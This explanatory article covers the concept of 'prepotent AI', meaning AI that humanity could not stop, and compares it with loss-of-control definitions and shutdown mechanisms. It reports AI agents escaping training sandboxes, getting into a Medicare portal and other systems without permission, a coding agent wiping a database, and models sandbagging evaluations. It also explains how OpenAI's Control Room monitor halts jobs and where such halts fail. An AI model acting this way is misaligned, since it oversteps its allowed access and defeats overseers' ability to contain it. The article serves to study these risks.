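# Prepotent AI: systems that humanity could not stop, and how close capabilities have come

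## What "prepotent AI" means

Prepotent AI is hypothetical artificial intelligence whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has changed it, in a way that no group of people could stop or reverse. Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at the Mila research institute in Montreal, introduced the term in 2020. "Prepotent" is an uncommon word meaning very powerful or predominant.

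The term comes from Critch and Krueger's 2020 report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which reviews twenty-nine lines of technical research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. They wanted to describe which future systems could pose that risk without guessing how those systems would work. They judged that AI in 2020 could not yet pose it because its abilities and range of uses were both too limited.

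The first part of the definition, "at least as impactful as humanity", means that the effects on the world must be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The second part, "unstoppable to humanity", means that no collective of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation. Critch and Krueger specify that the collective would fail even if all its members suddenly agreed that the transformation should end. A transformation still counts as unstoppable if people can change what form it takes but can't end it.

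The proviso excludes a lot, since people often fail to stop things only because they disagree. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch said he thinks that if everyone in the world agreed today to stop climate change, they would succeed. Giving up electricity would be much harder, but he thinks humanity could probably manage that too. He also imagined an AI salesman that goes door to door and covers every roof with very cheap solar panels. It would end the need for fossil fuels and upset relations between states, so it might well be transformative, but people could still stop it by agreeing not to answer the door.

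Critch's web page for *ARCHES* defines prepotent AI more loosely, as AI that people would find "impossible or very difficult" to turn off by acting together. Taken literally, that criterion also covers things like electricity. *ARCHES* mentions "near-prepotent" technology without defining it, but the term most naturally means AI that people could still stop, though only with exceptional speed, expense or coordination. It is hard to say where "very difficult" becomes "impossible".

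Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate. A single chatbot qualifies, and so do the trading programs of a dozen rival banks taken together. A prepotent system therefore need not be a single agent, have goals, or contain any part that is generally intelligent. In the interview, Critch compared an AI system to a strawberry on a slice of toast, and AI technology to jam spread over the whole slice. A developer may judge, perhaps correctly, that one system threatens nobody, but that judgement doesn't apply to all the copies and modified versions that other people go on to make.

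### Transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable AI

Prepotent AI is the middle of three nested categories. The broadest is transformative AI, a term from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that corresponds roughly to the clause about scale. The narrowest is "misaligned prepotent AI", which Critch and Krueger also call "unsurvivable AI".

| Category | What puts a system in it | What people can still do after deployment |
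| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative AI | Effects as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Perhaps stop or reverse the change, even after it has happened |
| Prepotent AI | Such effects, which no collective of humans can stop or reverse | Perhaps channel or direct the change |
| Unsurvivable AI | Conditions in which the human species cannot survive | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

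Alignment usually means that an AI system behaves well by the values of some person or group, and Critch and Krueger found no clear way to apply the idea to humanity as a whole. They used human survival as the threshold because it is concrete. Critch told an interviewer that treating extinction as the threshold of misalignment is a value judgement. He would have preferred to speak only of "unsurvivable" AI, which is the less confusing term, but some readers of the draft preferred "misaligned". The interviewer pointed out that some futures that count as "aligned" under this definition might be worse than extinction. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, a passage left out of the report that Critch published separately, describes misaligned AI more broadly, as at odds with humanity's "collective survival and flourishing".

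Critch and Krueger use the term "extinctive" AI for a category between prepotent and unsurvivable AI. People could not stop the transformation such a system would bring about, and it would lead to their extinction even though they could have saved themselves at every point along the way. Critch and Krueger set the category aside because they suspect that most prepotent systems would be unsurvivable anyway, since people can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions.

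Prepotent AI is not harmful by definition. Critch could imagine an unstoppable technology that builds infrastructure for everyone's health and education and looks after people forever. He still argues that nobody should build prepotent AI, because people can gradually correct a bad setting only while they keep control.

A system can enter any of these categories after people have started using it. Critch and Krueger define a "prepotent AI deployment event" as either the deployment of a technology that is already prepotent or the moment at which a technology already in use becomes so. They treat the two alike because humanity's loss of control from that point on may be much the same. Since the categories are nested, the dates must come in order:

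T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(unsurvivable)

The dates may coincide, or years may separate them, and a system that reaches the first stage need never reach the others.

Software that could be stopped when it was released might later become unstoppable through updates or learning. Critch's remarks on electricity suggest a less dramatic route, in which a society comes to depend on a technology until removing it is no longer practical. He called this kind of entanglement "a major mechanism" by which AI could become prepotent. On that account, prepotence depends partly on the people around the system, so a program that was easy to switch off in its first year might be impossible to do without by its tenth.

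Suppose that system A builds system B, and B makes the Earth uninhabitable. Critch and Krueger leave open whether A "brought about" the result, and note that anyone making a scientific claim that a system is safe in this respect would first have to settle that question.

### Why the definition does not start from superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the debate, defined superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Critch and Krueger accept that such an intellect would plausibly be enough to threaten human survival, but they had two reasons for starting from a different concept.

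One is that the bar is too high, because an AI system might be able to overwhelm humanity with only some of the abilities on Bostrom's list. Critch did not want work on the danger to wait until systems had the rest. CHAI (2020), in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"*, accordingly described prepotence as a weaker property than superintelligence and likely to appear earlier.

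The other reason is that Critch and Krueger wanted a concept that would still apply if the danger came from something other than a rational agent, such as many unremarkable systems interacting. Bostrom's argument that superintelligence would probably be unstoppable relies on the "instrumental convergence thesis", the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. That argument seems to require something close to a rational agent, with goals and plans.

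*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that concludes that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment would be irreversible. The 2020 definition instead makes irreversibility a requirement for calling a system prepotent, so anyone using it has to show that a system could meet that requirement.

Critch and Krueger name three capabilities that might each suffice in principle:

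- Technological autonomy is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals in new research and engineering.
- Replication speed would suffice if AI systems could copy themselves and use up the Earth's physical resources too quickly for human civilization to intervene.
- Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, whether suddenly or little by little.

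They call these "minimum viable existential risks". The list shows that prepotence is conceivable without general superintelligence, but it does not specify how much of any one ability would be enough.

Bostrom's book contains another concept closer to prepotence, the "decisive strategic advantage", which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let whoever holds it dominate the world completely. Either can exist without the other. A government might win such an advantage using AI that it could switch off at will. That AI would not be prepotent, because a collective of humans, the government, could still stop it. Conversely, a network of automated companies might transform the planet without anyone seeking domination or being in a position to enjoy it. No one would hold a decisive strategic advantage, but the network would still be prepotent if humanity could not intervene.

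An October 2020 blog post, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, raised the question of whether a superintelligence that is not prepotent is a meaningful idea. Under the 2020 definition, it seems to be. A superintelligent system that only answered its operators' questions, and let them shut it down, would not be unstoppable. Whether anyone could rely on it to stay that way is a separate question, which depends on the difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

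### Capability, propensity and evaluation

Researchers distinguish an AI system's capabilities, meaning what it can do, from its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. A model may be able to write a computer virus but refuse nearly every time someone asks. An evaluation is a test of either one. Testers measure a capability by giving the model tasks and counting how many it completes. They might measure a propensity by staging a situation where cheating is easy and counting how often the model cheats.

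Prepotence involves both ability and propensity. The definition concerns what would happen if people deployed a system, so an ability that the system never used would not be enough. Critch and Krueger write that technologically autonomous AI might build prepotent systems "if so directed by whatever decision process determines its priorities". Whether that condition is met depends on the system's propensities or on what the people in charge instruct it to do. Prepotence also depends on how well people could respond, which no test of a model alone can measure.

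Evaluations are weak evidence even for the parts they address. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written for policymakers, judges current methods unreliable for measuring both capabilities and propensities. In one study it describes, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Experiments have also found models "sandbagging", which means performing worse in a test than they do elsewhere. These results make it easier to imagine the risk that Critch and Krueger call "unrecognized prepotence", in which developers release a prepotent system without realising that it is prepotent.

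### Older warnings and later vocabulary

The worry is much older than the term "prepotent AI". In *TASRA*, a classification of society-wide risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) trace it to Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek's 1920 play about robots. The computer scientist Alan Turing raised it in a 1951 text called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", where he supposed that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He thought that they would not die, that they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

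Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), described the danger differently in 1960. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner might be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He warned more generally about machines that people cannot interfere with once started, because the action is "so fast and irrevocable" that it is over before anyone has the information to intervene. This is closer to prepotence than Turing's idea of machines that win by being cleverer than people, because the bottle factory does its damage without being intelligent.

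The October 2020 blog post welcomed the new term as naming a more useful property to study than superintelligence, since nobody would have to wait for superintelligence before taking the risk seriously. But the term does not seem to have spread widely. Critch himself did not use it in *TASRA*, which he wrote three years later with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The paper does express the idea behind the unstoppability clause in plainer language. Critch and Russell ask for institutions that would assess whether humanity "retains the ability to shut down or redirect" an economy run by algorithms.

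Other writers use different concepts to describe the risk. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns "APS" systems, which combine advanced capability with planning and strategic awareness. This brings back the agency that Critch and Krueger had tried to do without, but it explains much more definitely why a system would resist people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, instead argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small steps, without a hostile system or a single transformative advance.

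The phrase that did catch on is "loss of control", but people define it differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Other definitions focus on failures of oversight. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares several definitions and finds them too varied to produce a common one. Under the loosest definitions, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a chatbot that gets around one of its safety rules has technically escaped control. The same paper treats loss of control as a matter of degree, which can build up through drift and dependency. Prepotence is all or nothing, which makes it a clearer concept but poorly suited to describing the approach to the threshold.

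In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write about the subject at length rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, even when the systems involved are far below superintelligence. Critch and Krueger would presumably agree, but they reserved the term "prepotent" for changes on the scale of the planet.

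The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* comes closer to the definition of prepotent AI. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme for responding to such incidents on the difference between those two outcomes. "Impossible" corresponds to the unstoppability clause, and "extremely costly" to near-prepotent AI. But the report's definition has no explicit condition of scale, so a single runaway program that nobody could ever track down might satisfy its wording without being anywhere near prepotent.

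## What counts as being unable to stop a system

Whether people can stop an AI system depends on who tries, when they start, what they are prepared to lose and what tools they have. A technician with access to the machine can shut down a program that a foreign government could not reach. A week later, the same technician may be unable to stop it because it has copied itself to other companies' machines. Critch and Krueger's definition covers every possible collective of people, but largely leaves open the timing, the acceptable losses and the tools.

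A little notation helps to show where the gaps are. It is only an illustration, and Critch and Krueger do not use it. Let C be a collective of people, such as a company, a government or the whole of humanity. Let m(C, t) be the least cost at which C, starting at time t, could halt or reverse the transformation that a system is bringing about. Cost here includes lives and lost infrastructure as well as money, and if nothing C could do would work, m(C, t) is infinite. For a system with effects on the scale that the definition requires:

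- The system is prepotent at time t if m(C, t) = ∞ for every C.
- The system is near-prepotent at time t if m(C, t) is finite for some C, but stopping it would take more than real institutions would ordinarily pay or could organise.

Checking a single C, humanity as a whole, is enough to determine whether a system is prepotent. Adding people to a unanimous collective can't make its task harder, because the newcomers can stand aside while the original members do what they would have done anyway. So m is never higher for humanity as a whole than for any smaller group, and a system is prepotent exactly when m(humanity, t) is infinite. This check isn't enough for near-prepotence, because humanity as a whole has no treasury or chain of command. One has to consider what each existing institution could do, alone or with others.

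Some ways of stopping a system would do so much harm that they would defeat the purpose. Suppose people could stop a system only by starting a nuclear war that would kill everyone. Under a literal reading of the definition, that system is stoppable and therefore not prepotent. That result is useless for a concept meant to help people think about human survival, so it seems best to treat m as infinite whenever stopping the system would cause human extinction. If a shutdown would kill half of humanity, m would still be finite, so the near-prepotent category has to cover a wide range of cases, including ones this severe.

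The definition also sets no deadline, so it is unclear whether people alive today "have the ability" to reverse a change if they could begin the clean-up but only their great-grandchildren could finish it. People may also be able to halt a change without being able to reverse it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* compares interrupting a harmful process to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which does not stand the fallen ones up again. Critch and Krueger count a system as prepotent only if people can do neither. On the most natural reading, then, a system that permanently destroyed every rainforest before people switched it off would not have been prepotent.

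### Three cases

The simplest case is an agent running in one data centre. For the company that owns the building, m may be no more than a few hours of lost revenue. For most other collectives it may be infinite, but one collective that can stop the agent is enough to rule out prepotence. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University puts such incidents in his mildest class, where containment disrupts at most one facility.

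Even in this case, switching off the agent may not undo what it has done. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that writes and spreads malware exploiting many unknown software flaws before its operators terminate it. The malware remains after the agent is gone. Since m measures what it takes to end the transformation, it has to include dealing with whatever the agent left behind.

Delay can also make a system harder to stop. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has begun to operate independently but still relies on computers that people can identify. He expects containment to suddenly become much harder when the window closes. He thinks people are unlikely to face an incident that requires shutting down just two or three data centres, because one too big for a single data centre would probably involve a system spread across many. If he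 is right, m does not rise smoothly over time, and people who wait to see whether the problem grows may get no intermediate warning.

Now suppose that copies of the agent are running in many countries, on rented servers and household devices. Each copy may be unsophisticated. A single government can clear its own territory, but Gruetzemacher argues that no nation could manage such an incident without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. For most countries, m is infinite or includes the harm from something close to war, but it may be finite for a broad enough coalition.

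The coalition might also have to keep the restrictions in place for as long as dormant copies survive, because relaxing them would bring the original problem back. The total burden would therefore depend on how long the restrictions last as well as how severe they are. Gruetzemacher notes that people could leave networks disconnected indefinitely or replace the infrastructure, but he doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage had already come close to threatening human existence. If the copies were also transforming the planet, this would be a clear example of near-prepotence, because a remedy exists but no institution would be likely to adopt it in time.

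With automated infrastructure, by contrast, everyone may know exactly how to turn the system off. Suppose AI systems run the power grid, the ports and food distribution. Turning them off would be technically easy but harmful, because everything that depends on them would stop working. Gruetzemacher expects that an emergency shutdown of power and production would affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. He calls the route to this position "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI over years while their own skills decline and oversight weakens. In the notation, m rises steadily even though no system has done anything hostile.

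The harm a shutdown would cause, m, need not rise to infinity. Food reserves and spare capacity reduce it, and Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the population to come through it. Preparation therefore narrows the gap between m and the harm institutions are willing to accept, because it lowers m and raises what they will accept. He also suggests acting when the damage from an incident is roughly as large as the damage containment would cause. This rule is sensible if people can measure the damage from the incident. For the most drastic measures, though, he wants very high confidence that the threat is real, and he concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. If m is rising in the meantime, an institution could follow the rule and still act too late.

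### Problems with the unanimity clause

Prepotence is a test of the most favourable case, because it supposes that everyone suddenly agrees. If people could easily end a transformation, but only if every government cut off its data centres within the same hour, then m(humanity, t) would be small and the system would not be prepotent. In practice nobody could arrange such a shutdown, and to the people living through the transformation it would look just as unstoppable as one caused by a prepotent system.

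The clause is still worth having because, without it, whether a system counted as "prepotent" would depend more on international politics than on the technology. The near-prepotent category can include the systems that the clause excludes, so it is the more pressing category for anyone planning a response.

Critch and Krueger discuss how well people might coordinate once near-prepotent systems exist, but decline to predict it. Their hopeful example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. Their discouraging examples are the "flash crash" of May 2010, which competing firms' trading algorithms jointly caused, and the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind the machine gun. The Montreal Protocol is reassuring about AI only if stopping a system remains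 manageable for about fourteen years.

It is also unclear how much the clause assumes. It explicitly assumes that everyone wants the transformation to end, but not that everyone knows what is happening, agrees on a plan or can communicate. The earlier argument that newcomers can simply stand aside depends on humanity being perfectly organised. If the clause assumes only a shared goal, a system could be prepotent because it had destroyed people's means of communicating, even though they all wanted it gone. This narrower reading is closer to the text and more realistic, but it makes prepotence depend partly on human organisation again, which the clause seemed designed to prevent.

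Persuasion, one of the three routes to prepotence that Critch and Krueger name, doesn't fit easily with either reading. The clause assumes that people suddenly change their minds, so a system whose only power over people was their belief in it would be stoppable by definition. Persuasion seems able to produce prepotence only where people cannot take back what they have given the system.

### AI on the human side, and a weaker humanity

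The definition refers to "humans" without specifying what equipment they may use. They can clearly use some tools, but it is much less clear whether they may use other AI systems. Elsewhere in their report, Critch and Krueger describe "existential safety systems", organisations made up of people, automated tools or both, whose tasks might include sending shutdown commands to dangerous machines. They evidently expected people to have automated help, but the definition doesn't settle whether such help is allowed, and the answer could determine whether a given system is prepotent.

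If AI tools count, m can fall as defensive AI improves, and a system that would have been prepotent in 2030 might not be in 2035. But people must be able to control the defensive AI. Gruetzemacher discusses a proposal from the research organisation RAND for a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down a rogue system, and he thinks it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. People who released it might stop the rogue system but be unable to stop the hunter/killer. Critch and Krueger allow any collection of automated units to count as one system, so the two together could be prepotent even though neither was on its own. A reasonable rule would be to count AI tools as part of a collective's means only while the collective can still direct them and switch them off.

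A system can also become prepotent without changing. Critch and Krueger call one version of this "conversion by external failures". In their example, a conflict between humans destroys resources or the ability to coordinate, and AI systems that were survivable become unsurvivable. They describe this as a route to unsurvivable AI, but the same reasoning applies to the broader category of prepotent AI. If a war destroys the institutions that could have stopped a system, the system becomes harder to stop without gaining any new ability.

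This complicates certifying systems as safe. A finding that a model is not prepotent applies to the model and the state of the world on a particular date, and inspecting the model could not reveal that the finding no longer held. Because the finding depends partly on the state of the world, peace and functioning governments provide some of the protection that people usually expect from technical safeguards.

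### Later definitions of loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control have moved in stages towards distinguishing cases where regaining control is costly from cases where it is impossible. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) observed that an irreversible loss of control of some AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". Critch and Krueger similarly treat prepotence and misalignment as separate questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) then defined loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". That wording depends partly on what people know, since a path may exist that nobody can see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead required that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

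The 2026 wording is broader than prepotence because it includes near-prepotent cases, but in practice it is narrower in one respect. The report discusses only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. It sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they lose control without the systems resisting. A planet that ran on automated infrastructure nobody could survive without would be a standard case of prepotence, but the report's discussion would not cover it.

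*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides loss of control into degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found forty scenarios, of which only twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They then sorted outcomes by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gave them three categories:

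- "Deviation" covers harm below about $1.4 billion that people can easily contain. Their examples of present-day incidents include a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing.
- "Bounded loss of control" covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the twelve scenarios belong here.
- "Strict loss of control" covers harm that is both maximal and permanent. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

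The bounded category overlaps with near-prepotence, but its $1.4 billion threshold is far too low to match the scale of the agricultural revolution. The strict category sounds like prepotence but is closer to unsurvivable AI. Stix and colleagues consider only harmful outcomes, so their scheme doesn't cover an unstoppable system that looked after people well.

Their chart also cannot separate how much harm a change does from how hard it is to stop, and prepotence depends on that distinction. They had no separate estimates of persistence, so they used the same economic figure for both severity and persistence. The chart therefore cannot show a change that is hard to stop but does little harm, or one that does enormous harm but is easy to stop.

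Gruetzemacher's taxonomy, which draws the same line between costly and impossible, comes closest to prepotence. He says that impossible cases need not end in extinction, though he expects them to lock in a poor future indefinitely. Unlike the international report, he includes accidental loss of control through dependence or through many systems interacting. His impossible category is therefore nearly the same as prepotence, apart from his focus on catastrophe. He also argues that better security engineering could turn impossible cases into extremely costly ones. In the notation, this means acting in advance to reduce m from infinity to a finite number. That seems right, and it also follows from the 2020 definition, although Critch and Krueger do not put it that way.

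Other recent definitions depend on whether one particular group can control the system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition on which control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) focuses on the operator instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about that work describes models that depart from authorised limits until "a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes".

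Both definitions are much weaker than prepotence. A developer who can't steer a system may still be able to unplug it, and a government may be able to stop a system that its operator can't. Uuk and colleagues examined nineteen empirical studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious limitations. That verdict concerns developers losing control of a system that seeks power, and provides very little evidence about whether humanity as a whole could stop such a system.

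Chin and colleagues instead ask what people can no longer do. They define control as setting and achieving goals, and insist that it is always relative to who is in control and at what level. A court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control, while the country may still feed itself and hold elections. By this standard, people have been losing control of things for a long time, so it is a much lower threshold than prepotence.

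It is more useful as an explanation of why m might become infinite. On their account, people who want to achieve something must be able to notice what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, with enough capacity to overcome obstacles. Their efforts must also work toward roughly the same goal. A failure in any of these could be enough to make m infinite. Even with ample physical means of shutting down a system, humanity would fail if it never noticed the problem, or if the system changed its behaviour faster than governments could make decisions.

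The two concepts can also differ in the other direction. Chin and colleagues hold that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. For example, a prepotent system might reliably supply food, medicine and safety, and let people direct most of its work. People would still set and achieve goals, and so would remain in control of a great deal. The one goal they could not achieve would be to end the arrangement, and they might not find that out until they tried.

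## The means people have of stopping an AI system

Stopping an AI system takes five steps. People have to notice what it is doing, attribute the activity to a particular system, settle who may order a halt, interrupt the activity and keep it from starting again. The first four determine how long the system runs:

T(halt) = T(notice) + T(attribute) + T(authorise) + T(interrupt)

In practice the steps can overlap, so the sum is an upper estimate. The fifth has no fixed end, since dormant copies may survive.

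### The developer's own halt

The easiest case is a developer stopping a model that runs on the developer's own computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the company's safeguards from training to public release, including a central system called Control Room that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system tracks the jobs that run models across the company's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

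凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops jobs. Separate monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. This can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because recent permissions are stored temporarily, a delay OpenAI hopes to eliminate. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again, so an agent that disabled it would also stop itself.

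The 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitor has decided to intervene. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a much longer delay on 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room. An agent reached the public internet from a training sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, so over nine-tenths of the delay came after the monitoring system had detected the problem. OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said that it would not resume training the model involved.

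According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI's November arrangements keep training offline and automatically stop a job if monitoring detects that a model has got online. But OpenAI had also expected the September run to stop automatically, so a halt mechanism is only worth relying on if someone regularly checks that it works.

None of these methods can stop a copy of the model on somebody else's computers. A trained model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run it. Control Room works because OpenAI's own software requires its permission. Software on a stranger's server lacks that check, so neither cancelling the job at OpenAI nor shutting down Control Room has any effect there. The developer would have to find the server and persuade its owner to turn it off, or get a court or government to compel the owner.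 If the developer has published the weights, there may be thousands of owners. Control Room also can't stop an ordinary program that the model has already started on another machine, because it stops only the model's output.

A developer may be unable to stop every copy of a system, even among those it runs itself. Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that large models run across data centres around the world, which are built to avoid single points of failure and may not all be under the company's control. OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing its public services, which 凤凰网 describes as more centralised than its research systems.

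### Noticing the activity and telling the people affected

To notice that a system is misbehaving, people need records of what it did and a person or program to check them in time. If the activity affects outsiders, those outsiders also have to find out, because only they can inspect and repair their own machines.

In June 2026 an OpenAI research model got into a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's own account, gives most of the dates:

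| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June | The model gains access | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity in its records | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | 89 |
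| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 23 September | The prime minister makes the breach public | 97 |

About two-thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI noticed the Medicare access. It found the access only while reviewing earlier training and testing after a different incident in July. In the July incident, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models undergoing cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without that incident, the access might have gone unnoticed for longer.

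The other 26 days or so passed between discovery and notification. OpenAI said it had planned to send a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The Australian agency was slow too. It checked the inbox once a day, and first asked for details 12 days after OpenAI's email.

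The delay seems to have done little damage. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held aggregated statistics (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). But if the model had left something harmful running on the servers, Services Australia would have had twelve weeks less to find it.

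By September, OpenAI's monitoring could flag an agent's internet access within minutes, so the eight weeks it took to find the Medicare access probably don't reflect how quickly its monitoring works now. Notifying outsiders is harder to speed up, because companies have to admit an embarrassing mistake before they fully understand it, and the recipient has to recognise what they have received.

### Attributing the activity

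Australia learned which system was responsible because the system's developer admitted it. If no developer comes forward, investigators have to work out whether an attack came from a government, criminals or an AI system acting on its own. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND built around this problem.

The "Robot Insurgency" scenario ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The four sessions had fourteen, thirteen, twelve and eleven players. Of these fifty, seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts. Nine of the twelve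 players in the third session were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had a government background.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

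The players' preferred response depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess would waste time and might turn the country whose help mattered most into an enemy.

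Players in every session therefore asked for faster ways of analysing and attributing AI-enabled attacks. Many pointed out that most people able to do this work are employed by private companies, and that the government would depend on network owners for information about what the agents were doing. Players also suggested measures that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

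Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as widely as in the second turn. This is weak evidence about a real crisis, because the designers chose how far the agents spread and nobody tested a response against them. The sessions are better evidence of what experienced officials would find they lacked. The scenario may also have been easier than a real crisis, since the players had the culprit confirmed after only a week.

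### Deciding who may order a halt

Someone also needs the legal power to order a shutdown and the practical means to enforce it. In September 2026 American politicians were still arguing about who should have them, and Stan describes two rival bills. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked, would leave control of the switch with the companies. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

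There is a case for relying on either companies or ministers to stop an AI system. A company knows its own systems and can act within seconds, but it has commercial reasons to hesitate and no authority over anyone else's machines. A minister could order several companies to act, but would rely on them to explain what was happening. Responsibility can also be unclear from the start. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news item on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. The model had got online because an independent testing company had made a configuration error. In such a case, the developer, the tester and the victim each control part of what has to be shut down.

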